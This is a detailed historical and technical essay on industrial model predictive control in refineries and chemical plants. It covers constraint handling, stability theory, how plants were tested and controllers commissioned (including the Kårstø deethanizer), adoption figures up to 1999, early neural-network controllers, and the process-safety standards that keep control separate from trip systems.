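Garcia and Morshedi tried QDMC on a pyrolysis furnace, which uses heat to crack hydrocarbons. The MVs were the fuel gas pressures at three sets of burners, and the CVs were the temperatures of the gas stream in three zones. The controller ran every half minute, planned three moves for each MV, and checked ten predicted values of each temperature against its limits.

In the first test, the setpoint rose by 3 degrees Fahrenheit in zone B and fell by 3 degrees in zone C. The fuel pressure in zone B soon reached its upper limit. QDMC held it there, and the temperatures did not all reach their setpoints until the limit was relaxed. Unlike QDMC, a PID controller in that position keeps adding up the error while its valve can do no more, and it overshoots later because it has to work off the accumulated total.

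The second test raised one setpoint by 3 degrees. QDMC kept this change from pushing the temperatures past their limits, but unmeasured disturbances often did so, and the controller then brought the temperatures back smoothly. Garcia and Morshedi concluded that QDMC could take a plant from one set of limits to another without violations. The furnace results support this for the fuel pressures, which the controller set itself. For the temperatures, they show only that QDMC corrected violations quickly and smoothly.

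They reported good results on many other Shell processes, with up to 12 MVs and 12 CVs. But speed remained a concern, and the DMC product sold in the late 1990s went back to an approximation. It fixed any MV that was about to break its limit, then solved the least-squares problem again without that MV. Qin and Badgwell found this hard to justify for a refinery controller that had a minute to compute.

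### When no move satisfies every limit

A quadratic program finds the best move that satisfies all the inequalities. If no such move exists, the problem is infeasible and the program returns no move. This can happen because of a large disturbance, a valve that is out for maintenance, or limits that no longer suit the conditions. QDMC's users had no clear rule for what the controller should do next, although it had to do something every minute.

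For example, a distillation column's controller might normally adjust both the reflux and the steam. If an operator takes over the steam, the controller can adjust only the reflux. When the reflux changes by *q*, the impurity in the top product settles at 6 − 0.5*q* percent, and the pressure drop across the column, which warns of flooding, settles at 9.5 + 0.5*q* psi. Keeping the impurity within its limit of 5 percent requires *q* to be at least 2. Keeping the pressure drop within its limit of 10 psi requires *q* to be at most 1, so the controller cannot meet both limits.

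If both limits are hard, meaning that the calculation may not break them, there is no solution. One remedy is to make them soft, so that the calculation may break a limit but adds a penalty that grows with the square of the violation. With equal penalties, it minimizes (1 − 0.5*q*)² + (0.5*q* − 0.5)², which gives *q* = 1.5 and breaks both limits by 0.25. Another remedy is to rank the limits. The controller satisfies the most important one first, then uses any remaining freedom to get as close as it can to satisfying the next.

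| Rule | *q* | Impurity (limit 5) | Pressure drop (limit 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft limits, equal penalties | 1.5 | 5.25 | 10.25 |
| Soft limits, flooding penalty 9 times larger | 1.1 | 5.45 | 10.05 |
| Flooding ranked first | 1.0 | 5.50 | 10.00 |
| Purity ranked first | 2.0 | 5.00 | 10.50 |

Engineers objected to soft limits because, as the second row shows, the pressure drop ends up slightly above 10 however large the flooding penalty is. The penalty depends on the square of the excess, which is almost zero when the excess is very small. (A penalty proportional to the excess itself avoids this if its weight is large enough, and at least one product in the 1999 survey used one.) Most operators would rather accept some impure product than risk a flooded column, and ranking the limits lets the engineer specify this directly. The ranking has to be right, because a controller set to put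 purity first will push the column towards flooding, as the last row shows.

Instead of following a fixed ranking, the computer can search for the least harmful set of limits to give up. Nikolaou notes that this problem is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every case quickly. With 40 limits there are about a trillion combinations. A ranking avoids this search by using a list that people wrote in advance, perhaps months before the situation arose.

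IDCOM-M, which the control company Setpoint first applied in 1987, handled ranked hard limits as well as soft ones. Richalet's firm, Adersa, sold a similar version as HIECON. Both belong to what Qin and Badgwell call the third generation of MPC, and both stopped adding every goal into one weighted sum. In such a sum, a large enough fuel saving can outweigh a small temperature violation, and with dozens of variables it was hard to find weights that prevented this. IDCOM-M first brought the CVs as close as possible to where they should be, then used any remaining freedom to move the MVs towards their most economical values.

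Every product in Qin and Badgwell's survey kept limits on MVs hard, because the controller sets the MVs itself and can nearly always keep them within sensible limits. Most products used soft limits for CVs when they computed the moves.

### Deciding where to settle

Setpoint's later software, and almost every product by 1999, split the calculation into two steps. Each time the controller runs, it first works out where the unit should settle, using only the final effect of each MV and the current estimate of disturbances. Then it computes the moves that will take the unit there.

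The plant's hourly optimizer supplies a target, but conditions may have changed since it ran. A compressor may have lost capacity in the afternoon heat, or an operator may have tightened a limit. In *Model Predictive Control*, Seborg and colleagues explain that the controller's first step finds the nearest or most profitable point that is still attainable. They add that this step usually makes more money than the second.

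When the economics in this step are linear, the most profitable point always lies at a corner where limits meet, as Cutler saw on his cracker in the 1960s. Noise in the measurements shifts the limits slightly from one minute to the next, and the best corner can shift with them, so the target jumps about and the controller follows it. Engineers smoothed the signals or penalized changes in the target, but this slowed the response to real disturbances. Several vendors replaced the linear objective with a quadratic one, whose best point need not be at a corner and moves less.

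### Losing a valve, a sensor or an MV

A controller with 20 manipulated variables (MVs) can handle 40 controlled variables (CVs) because most CVs only have to stay within a range, and a CV well inside its range needs no correction. Roughly speaking, each CV that sits at a limit or has to meet a setpoint uses up one MV, and the controller can use the spare MVs to increase profit. The number of spare MVs can change at any minute, so by the late 1980s controllers had to work out at each run which variables were still available.

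When a valve is fully open, the controller can still close it, so the software lets that MV move in one direction only. But the PID loop that uses the valve can no longer hold its measurement at the setpoint. Darby, Harmse and Nikolaou point out in *MPC*, a review of industrial practice, that the model is then wrong for every CV that depends on that loop. Engineers therefore often include the valve's position as an extra CV with its own range, so that the controller backs away before the valve reaches its limit. If the valve is at its limit more than a quarter of the time, Darby and colleagues suggest letting MPC move it directly.

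An operator can also take an MV away from the controller, for instance by switching its PID loop to manual. The controller then treats the MV as a disturbance variable (DV). It no longer moves that flow, but still predicts how the operator's changes to it will affect the CVs and adjusts the remaining MVs accordingly.

Failed sensors were harder to handle. Engineers marked each controlled variable in advance as critical or noncritical. In two leading products of the 1990s, the controller shut itself off at once if it lost a critical measurement. If it lost a noncritical one, it used the model's prediction instead. One of the two products stopped controlling that variable after a set time, which was sensible, since a prediction drifts further from the true value the longer it goes without a measurement to correct it.

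Qin and Badgwell thought that a practical controller should keep running when it loses some of its variables and do the best it can with the rest. That way, the console operator doesn't suddenly have to coordinate the whole unit by hand. But the controller then often runs with a combination of variables that nobody designed it for, and some of these combinations are dangerous.

Suppose two temperatures in a cracker's regenerator respond almost identically to two MVs. One unit of the first MV raises both temperatures by 1 degree. One unit of the second raises the first temperature by 1 degree and the second by 0.95. To raise the first temperature by 1 degree without changing the second, the controller has to increase the second MV by 20 units and cut the first by 19. If the second MV actually raises the second temperature by only 0.90 degrees per unit, these moves lower that temperature by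 a degree. Engineers call such a problem ill-conditioned. A controller with all its sensors working may never face it, because it has other ways to control the unit.

In the 1988 paper that first described IDCOM-M, Grosdidier, Froisy and Hammann simulated this situation. The controller held three CVs on a regenerator: flue gas composition, flue gas temperature and catalyst bed temperature. It could move the feed oil, the recycled oil and the air. When the oxygen analyzer failed, only the two temperatures remained, and they respond to the MVs in very similar ways. A supervisory program found the remaining problem ill-conditioned and followed a preset priority to control only the flue gas temperature. When the researchers repeated the failure with the supervisor off, the controller made erratic moves that they judged unacceptable.

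This was one scenario, simulated by the people who had built the controller. But the fault is a property of the process, so any controller that tries to hold both temperatures independently will run into it. Other vendors relied on the penalty on moves, which discourages large opposing moves but leaves a small error in both temperatures.

### What a limit binds

Seborg and colleagues note that a limit on a controlled variable (CV) applies to its predicted value, after the latest correction, because the future value does not exist yet. The real temperature or pressure can break the limit even when every prediction satisfies it.

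In the column example, with flooding ranked first, the controller raises the reflux by 1 and predicts a pressure drop of exactly 10, which is the limit. If each unit of reflux actually raises the pressure drop by 0.7, rather than the 0.5 in the model, the pressure drop settles at 10.2. At the next run the controller adds the difference of 0.2 to its later predictions and cuts the reflux by 0.4. This feedback lowers the pressure drop to about 9.9, and it then approaches 10 over a few more runs.

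Feedback cannot correct a sensor error. If the instrument reads 0.3 too low, the controller holds the reading at 10 while the column stays at 10.3, and it makes no correction because its prediction matches the measurement. The products in Qin and Badgwell's survey generally detected a faulty sensor only when its reading left a preset range, and generally missed drift within that range. Even a hard limit on an MV applies only to the value that MPC sends to the PID loop, which a sticking valve may not follow.

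Shell's research group in France developed SMOC in the late 1980s, partly to handle limits better by improving predictions. The engineers had in mind a hydrotreater, a unit that treats oil with hydrogen, with four reactor beds in series, each with a maximum temperature. The usual DMC correction handles each CV separately, so an unexpected temperature rise in the first bed does not change the forecast for the other three, although the heat will reach them. SMOC used a Kalman filter, which combines the model with the latest measurements to estimate conditions that no instrument measures directly, including disturbances. The filter came from the optimal control theory that refineries had passed over in the 1960s. Shell added a quadratic program to enforce the limits.

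### What the proofs guarantee

A control system is stable if the process settles back to its target after a disturbance rather than swinging more and more widely. Without limits, a DMC controller multiplies predicted errors by fixed numbers, and engineers can test its stability with standard methods. With limits, those numbers change whenever the set of active limits changes. If each of 20 MVs can be free, at its upper limit or at its lower limit, there are about 3.5 billion combinations, and limits on the CVs add more.

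Nikolaou credits the first working proofs that these controllers bring a process to its target to Mayne and Michalska in 1991 and to Rawlings and Muske in 1993, almost two decades after the first industrial controllers. The main argument assumes that the controller scores each plan by adding up its future squared deviations from target and its squared control effort, and that every plan must end with the process exactly at its target. Suppose the best plan scores 100, with 40 of that coming from the first step. The controller takes that step. One minute later, the rest of the plan, with "stay at the target" added to the end, is still available and scores 60. The controller picks the best plan available, so its new plan scores 60 or less. The score therefore falls at every step by at least the amount the last step contributed. It can't fall below zero, so those amounts must shrink towards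 zero, and the process must approach its target.

Later versions of the argument, by Mayne and co-workers, hold as long as the computer always finds a plan that satisfies the limits, even if it runs out of time before finding the best one.

The proof assumes much more than a refinery can provide. The model must be perfect, the controller must know the full state of the process, and nothing may disturb it. A plan that satisfies every limit must exist at the start, so the proof does not apply to the column that could not meet both of its limits. The limits must also stay the same. When an operator takes an MV away from the controller, the rest of the old plan may no longer be possible, and the score can jump. If there is still a plan that satisfies the limits, the proof applies again from that point, but it does not cover the jump. It also does not cover how quickly the process settles or how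 much money it makes in the meantime.

Nikolaou shows how much a perfect model matters with a standard test problem from Shell, a column that separates heavy oil, in which the model's accuracy is uncertain. A controller that had to end its plan at the target, with small penalties on moves, was unstable. Penalties more than 150 times larger made it provably stable for the whole range of model errors considered. Smaller penalties might also have worked, but a controller that cautious would be slow to make profitable changes.

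### Whether practice needed them

Industry could reply that thousands of controllers were running without a proof of stability. Qin and Badgwell report that practitioners did not regard stability as a serious problem. Practitioners wanted to know which variables to control, when a model was good enough to stop testing, and why a particular controller was performing badly.

Most refinery and chemical units settle on their own if nobody touches them, which makes them forgiving to control. Practitioners had also found parts of the stability theory by experience. Garcia and Morshedi recommended predicting far enough ahead to see the full effect of the last planned move, and found that this generally gave a stable controller. Doing so comes close to meeting the theorists' condition on where the plan must end. Darby and colleagues observe that most later products made the planned moves agree with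 the steady-state target, which has the same effect as that condition. The leading DMC product also switched itself off if its plan ended too far from the target.

However, the number of installations is weaker evidence of stability than it seems, because Qin and Badgwell's survey would also count a controller that oscillated until an operator switched it off. A plant can tolerate an occasionally unstable controller because the PID loops underneath keep working. The record therefore shows that these plants could tolerate instability with an operator present, but not how often it happened.

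Engineers used simulation to find bad cases before the controller went live. They tested each CV's response, forced violations of the main limits, and changed the model to see how much error the controller could tolerate. Qin and Badgwell accept that no testing can cover every combination. An example that Nikolaou takes from Zafiriou's work in the early 1990s suggests how easily testing could miss a bad case. The process has a short delay that the model leaves out. Without a limit on the output, the controller is stable for disturbances of any size. With the limit, it reacts nearly 19 times as strongly to each unit of excess, because it acts to remove the whole violation in one interval. It recovers from a disturbance of 1.70, but at 1.75 the output oscillates in growing swings. An engineer who had tested it only up to 1.70 would have approved the controller.

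## How a controller was tested and put into service, 1985 to 2000

Cutler managed the cracker on which he first tried DMC, so he had nobody else to convince. Qin and Badgwell date the first commercial DMC application to 1985. From then on, the installers often came from outside the plant and had to convince the people who ran it. By the mid-1990s, vendors' manuals described much the same routine. The installers chose the variables, tested the plant, fitted a model, simulated the controller, ran it on the live plant to make predictions without adjusting anything, and then closed the loop.

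*Implementation of MPC on a Deethanizer at Kårstø Gas Plant* (Aske, Strand and Skogestad, 2005) describes the routine in detail for one distillation column at a gas processing plant in Norway, including the controller's models and settings. The installation is a few years later than the vendors' first manuals, but the oil company Statoil, which supplied the software and the engineers, had been installing MPC in much the same way since 1997. The column has 34 trays and separates ethane, which leaves at the top, from propane and heavier liquids, which leave at the bottom. Some of the gas from the top fuels the plant's boilers. If the pressure controller's output goes above 65 percent, a valve opens and the excess gas burns in the flare.

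### Choosing the variables

*MPC in Statoil* (Strand and Sagli, 2003) recommends putting an experienced operator on the project team, full time if possible, because that person can later teach the others. Statoil preferred to train operators before the plant test and again when the controller was running.

The Kårstø team gave the controller two manipulated variables (MVs): the reflux flow and the setpoint of an existing temperature controller near the bottom of the column. The new controller could have adjusted the steam directly, but keeping the temperature controller left the operators' basic controls unchanged. Darby and colleagues give two technical reasons for the same choice. A PID loop corrects disturbances faster than a controller that runs once a minute, and on a column this arrangement makes MPC less sensitive to model errors. The controlled variables (CVs) were the propane in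 the ethane, the ethane in the propane, and the pressure controller's output. The only disturbance variable (DV) was the feed flow, which could fall by half in 15 minutes.

This stage cannot make up for a missing instrument. Nobody measured the pressure drop across the column, so the controller had no flooding limit. The purity analyzers took ten minutes per sample and were sometimes out of service, so the team estimated each purity from two temperatures in the column, using two months of plant records. Statoil's engineers checked such estimates against later measurements and refitted them by hand because they saw possible pitfalls in fully automatic refitting.

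A team can also include too many measurements. In *MPC in Column control* (2002), Åkesson, an engineer at the vendor ABB, describes a column at a BASF vitamin C plant in Denmark. The project began with all 12 available measurements. The engineers dropped those that improved the model too little. They then dropped some that did help a little, because a smaller controller was easier to maintain.

### Repairing the layer underneath

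The pre-test came next. Engineers stepped each MV to check the valves, instruments and PID loops, measure how long each CV took to settle, and collect data for a rough model. Darby and colleagues list the usual faults as sticking or wrongly sized valves, bad instruments and misplaced sensors. Cybernetica's *Case Gas processing*, a vendor's account of about 25 MPC installations at two sites, mentions retuning more than 100 PID controllers beforehand.

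These repairs had to come first because the model describes the plant together with its PID loops. If the temperature controller at Kårstø became slower, the purities would respond more slowly to a new setpoint, and the model would be wrong. Vendors therefore banned changes to PID tuning during the main test. The pre-test could find a valve that was already sticking, but not one that would start to stick a year later. *A Practical Guide to Dynamic Matrix Control* (2025), from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, still makes sound basic controls a condition of success.

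### The step test

Many vendors considered the step test the most important part of a project. Engineers moved each MV 8 to 15 times, usually one MV at a time, and watched the unit day and night for 5 to 15 days. Operators could intervene to avoid a critical situation, but they were not to coordinate their moves with the test. If an operator added steam every time the engineers added reflux, the data would show only the combined effect. Engineers could discard data from periods that an upset had spoiled.

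Darby and colleagues advise holding each move for a third of the settling time on average. If a unit takes three hours to settle and has 20 manipulated variables, a test that makes ten moves of each, one at a time, takes 200 hours, or a little over eight days.

The moves also had to be large enough to stand out from the normal fluctuations, and vendors aimed for a response at least six times the noise. If the noise is the typical error in measuring one response, a single move at that ratio gives the gain (the final effect of one unit of the MV) to within about 17 percent. Averaging eight moves cuts the error to about 6 percent, and averaging 15 cuts it to about 4 percent.

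Moves half as large would disturb the plant less, but the engineers would need four times as many for the same accuracy, and the eight-day test would take more than a month. Doubling the size would cut the number of moves to a quarter, but temperatures and pressures would swing twice as far on a unit full of flammable material. The tests that yield the most information per hour therefore bring the unit closest to its alarms. Rivera, Lee and colleagues, in *"Plant-Friendly" System Identification*, call a test "plant-friendly" if it is informative and still meets the demands of industrial practice. *Model life extension for continuous process* (2023) still advises keeping the moves as small and short as accuracy allows.

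Moving several MVs at once in unrelated patterns shortens the test. Kothare and Mandler, in *Novel Plant Test for MPC*, reported significant time savings from such a method at the gas company Air Products. But the effects can add up, so four MVs that can each shift a temperature by 2 degrees can together shift it by 8. Automatic tests with such patterns spread in the mid to late 1990s. Some engineers kept to manual tests because they learned how the process behaved by watching it, and Statoil stepped one MV at a time on units that were too sensitive for the combined moves.

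Nobody had a tool to tell when there was enough data. Qin and Badgwell conclude that engineers generally tested plants for longer than necessary, which added to the cost and meant more days of deliberate disturbance.

The Kårstø test took only two days. The engineers kept the reflux between roughly 90,000 and 98,000 kilograms per hour and varied the temperature setpoint within about one degree. The feed varied by less than 4 percent. The finished controller could move the reflux anywhere from 55,000 to 110,000, about seven times the range tested. A test with such small changes leaves much of the controller's range untried, and Qin and Badgwell warn that models fitted to test data generally can't predict well outside the range of that data.

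### From test data to a model

The identification software fitted nine models at Kårstø, one for each pair of variables, and graded them from A to D by their estimated error. The table shows the final effects, with the two impurities in percentage points.

| Change | Propane in top product | Ethane in bottom product | Pressure controller output (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflux up 1,000 kg/h | −0.36 (B) | +0.01 (D) | +1.6 (B) |
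| Temperature setpoint up 0.1 °C | +0.34 (B) | −0.08 (B) | −0.9 (B) |
| Feed up 1 percent | −0.03 (D) | +0.07 (C) | −0.4 (D) |

Suppose the operator wants 0.1 points less ethane in the bottom product and no change at the top. Raising the temperature setpoint purifies the bottom but sends more propane up the column, so the reflux has to rise too. According to these models, the setpoint has to rise by 0.15 degrees and the reflux by about 1,440 kilograms per hour. Before MPC, operators had to look for such combinations by hand several times a shift.

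The model of how reflux affects the bottom product has the lowest grade in the table, but the effect is small. If it were really zero, the correct temperature change would be 0.13 degrees instead of 0.15, and feedback would soon correct the difference, so the team kept the model.

The model of how the feed affected the top product had a more serious error. The team expected more feed to raise the propane in the top product, but the fitted model predicted a decrease. If the feed had fallen by half, the controller would have predicted about 1.7 points more propane and added some 4,700 kilograms per hour of reflux to counter it, although the propane was likely to fall. When the engineers collected data with larger feed changes, the fitted effect changed to the expected direction. The feed's effect on the pressure controller also changed sign, and they left it out of the model because it was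 small.

Engineers also checked that their models conserved mass. If a test indicated that each extra tonne of feed produced 0.45 tonnes more top product and 0.62 tonnes more bottom product, the total would be 1.07 tonnes, and the economic calculation would include 7 percent more product than the extra feed could supply. Scaling the two gains to 0.42 and 0.58 would remove this error.

Darby and colleagues describe a subtler problem. Suppose the two regenerator temperatures from the last section respond identically to both MVs, so no combination of moves can raise one without the other. A test with errors of 6 percent could easily put one of the four gains at 0.95 instead of 1. The controller then makes the same large opposing moves as before to raise the first temperature alone. On the real unit both temperatures rise, and the controller tries again. Engineers call this apparent independence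 a false degree of freedom. They removed it by forcing the gains into an exact ratio, but first they had to decide whether the small difference was real, and the test data often weren't enough to settle that. None of these checks catches a gain that has the right sign and satisfies the mass balance but is 30 percent too small.

### Rehearsals

Once they had a model, the engineers simulated the controller. At Statoil it took about a minute to convert a configured application into a simulated one, and engineers did most of the tuning in simulation. But the simulated plant normally used the same model as the controller, so if the wrong sign for the feed had stayed in the model, the simulation would not have revealed it. Engineers therefore repeated the simulation with deliberately wrong models. In the 1999 survey, only Honeywell's product did part of this automatically. The engineer entered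 the likely model error, and the software computed settings for the worst case.

The engineers still had to decide which errors and which combinations of limits to try. In *Linking Control Strategy Design and Model Predictive Control*, Downs, who worked at Eastman Chemical, which wrote its own MPC software, explains why MPC made this harder. An older control scheme on a column might have two modes, one that held the purity and one that cut the steam when the column was close to flooding, and an engineer could study both. An MPC controller has a different strategy for each combination of active limits, and there are far too many to study one by one. Downs warns that unless somebody has worked out how each will behave, the operators become "test pilots" for a black box.

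In the next rehearsal, the controller ran on the plant's computer and read live measurements, but its outputs were disconnected. Engineers compared its predictions with what happened, which could expose a swapped signal, a wrong unit or a badly wrong model. They had to check predictions made far enough ahead to be a useful test, because the controller corrected its predictions every minute, and even a forecast of no change is usually close one minute later.

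The 1959 plan for the first control computers had a similar stage, in which operators judged the computer's advice. In the later version, engineers judged the controller's forecasts, and only for the moves that operators happened to make. Operators seldom adjust four variables together every minute while the unit is at a limit, so engineers learned little from this stage about what would happen when the controller did.

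### Closing the loop

Statoil closed its loops gradually, until the whole application performed well. A controller of moderate size normally took two weeks to go from the step test to satisfactory running. Engineers could also reduce risk by limiting how far a controller could move the plant's inputs. In the Kårstø models, cutting reflux by 1,000 kilograms per hour adds about 0.36 points of propane to the top product. A controller that could cut reflux only that far could do little harm even with a bad model, and engineers could widen the range as they gained confidence in it. Strand and Sagli do not mention how wide Statoil's limits were at first.

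The final settings at Kårstø were cautious in other ways. The controller could raise the reflux four times as fast as it could lower it, which favored purity at the top. The team also divided the variables into two groups, so that if the estimate of the bottom purity failed, the controller would stop adjusting the temperature but keep controlling the top purity with the reflux.

Gain errors that had passed every check became visible once the loop was closed. Darby and colleagues put commissioning at two to three weeks, with 50 to 70 percent of the effort spent on models. If the real gain is twice the modeled one, every move is twice as large as it should be, and the unit may begin to cycle. Engineers could double the gain in the model, replace the model, or remove it. In the worst case they had to repeat part of the plant test. Making the controller more cautious was not enough, because it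 also uses the gains to calculate where the unit should settle.

Changing a gain takes minutes, but it also changes that gain's ratio to the others. In the regenerator example, correcting one gain by 5 percent could create a false degree of freedom. The corrected model therefore needed the same checks as the original, at a time when the project was under pressure to finish. From 1992, US plants also had to formally review changes to hazardous processes. Dennis Cima, who managed control systems at Chevron, told McMillan and Weiner in an interview for *The Route to Model Predictive Control Success* (2013) that his rule was to modify gains online for small changes in the process and to test again for major ones.

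On some distillation columns no single gain is right, because the same amount of reflux changes a product's purity much less when the product is already very pure. *Application of Dynamic Matrix Control to Moderate and High Purity Distillation Towers*, an early study of DMC, reports that a representative model of such columns was difficult to get and that the gains were updated during operation. The Kårstø team instead fitted its models to the logarithm of the impurities, which makes the response closer to linear, but the improvement was small. Control Global's *Multivariable Control of Distillation* describes a different problem, on columns where two PID temperature loops tend to cycle against each other and MPC cannot stop them by changing their setpoints.

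Statoil's engineers sometimes left out of the model an effect that the test had shown clearly, because including it would have led to moves the operators would not accept or would have threatened the stability of the process. This made the model less complete, but operators have less reason to switch off a controller when they understand its moves, such as why it is raising the reflux.

Two or three weeks of commissioning could not cover everything, because some limits matter only in certain seasons, such as when hot weather reduces cooling. A controller commissioned in March would not run in summer until after the project team had left. For this reason, and because models go out of date, Darby and colleagues wanted plants to have their own experts who could explain the controller's moves and fix it later.

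### What the controllers earned

At Kårstø, the controller made product purity much steadier. In a 20-day sample, the standard deviation of the impurity fell by 46 percent in the top product and by 56 percent in the bottom product. Over two months, flaring became 20 to 40 percent less frequent. The average purities hardly changed. The team calculated that the plant could save steam by allowing 1 to 1.5 points more impurity, but nobody had yet changed the targets. Steam use per tonne of feed fell by 2 percent, possibly because the propane was slightly less pure.

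The BASF column followed a similar course. The variation in its middle temperature was 2.9 times smaller in a later period with MPC than in a reference period of at least six weeks. Åkesson, from the vendor, forecast that the plant could therefore lower the temperature by 1.2 to 1.6 degrees and save about 10 percent of the steam.

Both improvements are far larger than the 10 to 20 percent reduction in variation that one large vendor gave as typical. The builders chose to publish these two cases, so they probably show MPC at its best. The before-and-after comparisons also include the effects of any other changes made in between, including repairs to the valves and PID loops, which might have helped on their own. A plant could separate these effects by switching the controller on and off in alternate weeks, but neither account reports such a trial.

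Strand and Sagli report that Statoil's projects typically paid for themselves in two to four months, but that the company rarely did a strict profit calculation afterwards. Chevron was more systematic. It used published statistical methods to estimate the gains, tracked performance the same way at every site, and had people screen the figures for bad data before managers saw them. McMillan recalled that the chemical company Monsanto compared a unit's normal results with those from its best period. The control improvements that followed cut the cost of goods by 4 percent on average, though they included much more than MPC.

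Payback times of a few months would explain why companies kept buying controllers even without careful audits. A project expected to repay its cost in three months would still do so in a year if the estimate were wrong by a factor of four.

### How far it had spread by 1999

In mid-1999, Qin and Badgwell asked vendors how many applications they had. The five vendors of linear MPC, the kind described so far, reported 4,542. Of these, 1,985 were in refining, 550 in petrochemicals and 144 in chemicals, and 1,601 were unclassified. *Industrial Model Predictive Control* (Badgwell and Qin, 2002) put the total, including nonlinear products, at about 4,600, about double the 2,200 in late 1995.

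These are the vendors' own estimates, and each vendor decided what to count. One application could be a controller for a whole chemical plant or an engine controller sold in thousands of copies. Adersa supplied 1,438 of the total, a figure from January 1996, and many of these were embedded in other equipment. But the survey left out controllers that companies such as ExxonMobil and DuPont had installed themselves under license.

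The largest application, at an olefins plant, had 603 outputs and 283 inputs. Its vendor, Aspen Technology, preferred one large controller wherever possible, while other vendors divided a plant into parts. Honeywell's largest application had 225 outputs and 85 inputs. Moving 283 inputs one at a time in a plant test, with ten one-hour moves each, would take almost four months, so the engineers must have tested several at once or assembled the model from smaller ones. Darby and colleagues recommend building models piece by piece but warn that false degrees of freedom become more common as controllers grow.

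No later count seems to cover the whole industry in the same detail. Soon after the survey, one vendor told Qin and Badgwell that its applications had grown by 80 percent. Statoil had 26 MPC applications according to the 2003 paper *MPC in Statoil*, and about 90, including some optimizers, according to Strand's 2012 lecture slides of the same title.

### The first neural-network controllers

The same survey found 93 applications of nonlinear MPC. Two of the products used neural networks, which learn curved relationships from examples and so suit processes such as polymer production, where linear models had done poorly. Pavilion Technologies reported 43 applications of its Process Perfecter and Aspen Technology reported 6 of its Aspen Target, together about one percent of all the MPC applications in the survey.

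Process Perfecter modeled the plant's steady-state behavior from its records and needed plant tests only for the dynamics, which saved much of the testing. But if operators add reflux whenever the impurity rises, the records show high reflux alongside high impurity, and a network trained on them may learn that reflux makes the product worse. Pavilion's software let engineers set bounds on the gains so that the controller could not use a gain with the wrong sign.

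Networks of this type also fail outside their training data, where their curves flatten out and the calculated effect of each MV falls towards zero. If a network calculates that a unit of fuel changes the temperature by 0.01 degrees when the real change is 1 degree, the controller may call for 100 units to correct a one-degree error, or it may not adjust the fuel at all because the calculated effect is so small.

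Aspen Target added a neural network's correction to a linear model's prediction. While running, it calculated a model confidence index that measured how reliable the network's prediction was, and it gradually reduced the correction as confidence fell. For example, if the linear model predicted a rise of 5 degrees and the network added 2, the combined prediction would be 7 degrees at full confidence and would drop to 5 well outside the training data.

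The linear model may be wrong outside the training range too, since it also came from limited data. But its gains stay constant, so the controller keeps behaving in a way that engineers could simulate beforehand. The index guarded against unfamiliar conditions but could miss errors caused by an aging catalyst or a drifting sensor, which can make a prediction wrong while every reading stays within the training range.

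## Why safety standards gave the optimizer no safety credit, 1992 to 2016

Testing could not rule out errors in an MPC controller. Meanwhile, regulators and standards committees were working out how to keep a plant safe when its control system makes an error. Their rules let owners run MPC as aggressively as they like within reviewed limits. But when engineers calculate how well a plant is protected against an explosion, they normally count MPC only as a possible cause of one.

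### The rule of 1992

On February 24, 1992, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US regulator of workplace safety, issued *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents*, a rule meant to prevent chemical accidents or limit their consequences for employees. The version in force in August 2026, published in eCFR as *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, covers most processes with 10,000 pounds or more of flammable gas or liquid in one place, including most large refinery units.

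Employers at covered plants must write down safe upper and lower limits for temperatures, pressures and flows, and the consequences of going outside them. A team that includes someone with experience of that process then analyzes the hazards, including what could happen if controls fail. Employers had to finish the first analyses by May 1997, while MPC was spreading through refineries, and must update them at least every five years.

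The rule also introduced management of change. Before altering a process, except to replace a part with its equivalent, the employer must consider the technical reason for the change, its effect on safety, the operating procedures, how long the change will last and who must authorize it. Operators must learn about the change before the unit restarts. The non-mandatory guidelines attached to the rule include "computer program revisions" among the changes. Commissioning an MPC controller clearly counts as a change, and editing one of its gains probably does too.

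The guidelines leave operators free to adjust the process within established limits, and call for such a review when someone wants to operate outside them. MPC would be impossible if each of its moves needed a review, but by the same reasoning people can review the limits and let the controller go anywhere inside them. In the earlier example of a temperature that must not exceed 500 degrees, raising the average from 490 to 495 stays within the limit, while raising the limit to 505 needs a review. The line isn't perfectly clear, since the guidelines also list changes in operating conditions "to improve yield or quality" as changes to manage.

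The rule sets no numerical limit on how often a control may fail, and it does not require a separate shutdown system. Employers must test controls, alarms and interlocks (logic that automatically stops equipment in a dangerous condition) and record who did each test and the results. They must also document that their equipment follows recognized good engineering practice, which leaves much of the detail to industry standards.

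### Targets for the trip

The American standard ISA-84 appeared in 1996. According to ISA, the International Society of Automation, it introduced two ideas that later standards copied. These were the safety lifecycle, a sequence of engineering work from the first hazard analysis to scrapping the equipment, and a numerical target for how reliably a protective function must work. According to another ISA account, the committee and its international counterparts agreed on terms such as "safety instrumented system" and "basic process control system" so that engineers everywhere had separate names for protection and ordinary control.

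Companies now had to assign a target safety integrity level (SIL) to each safety instrumented system, as Angela Summers explained in a 1998 paper whose abstract is on ICEweb. For a system that acts only when something goes wrong, the level depends on how often it fails when needed. A SIL 1 system fails between 1 time in 100 and 1 time in 10. Each higher level, up to SIL 4, lowers both limits tenfold.

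The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published IEC 61511, an international standard for the process industries, in 2003. The US adopted it the following year as the new ISA-84, which Goble, in *Separation between control and safety*, described as nearly word for word the same. Control Global's *ANSI/ISA standard affects existing SISs* mentions a grandfather clause for existing systems. The IEC published a second international edition in 2016 and amended it in August 2017 (consolidated text, *Functional safety*, 2017). A 2020 technical report, listed by iTeh Standards, explains the changes and common misconceptions.

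### Separate sensors, logic and valves

India adopted the 2003 standard unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/IEC 61511-1* (2003). A company that does not build its basic process control system to the safety standard must keep that system separate enough that it cannot compromise the trips. A device whose failure would create the need for a trip may serve both control and protection only if an analysis confirms that the overall risk is acceptable.

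The accompanying guidelines, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety* (2008), describe a level sensor that serves both the controller and the high-level trip and fails by reading low. The controller opens the valve to raise a level that is already too high, and the trip does nothing because it receives the same false reading. According to the guidelines, this kind of sharing is difficult to justify even for SIL 1. A shared valve has the same problem, because neither system can close it if it sticks open. Where a plant does share a valve, the trip normally cuts power at the valve's actuator, so the valve closes regardless of the signal from MPC or the PID controller.

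Sensor signals can safely pass from the trip to the controller through isolating circuits. Comparing them with readings from the controller's own instruments helps reveal drift, which the MPC products of the 1990s generally missed. If the trip has three sensors, the controller can use the middle reading, so that one bad sensor does not cause an upset.

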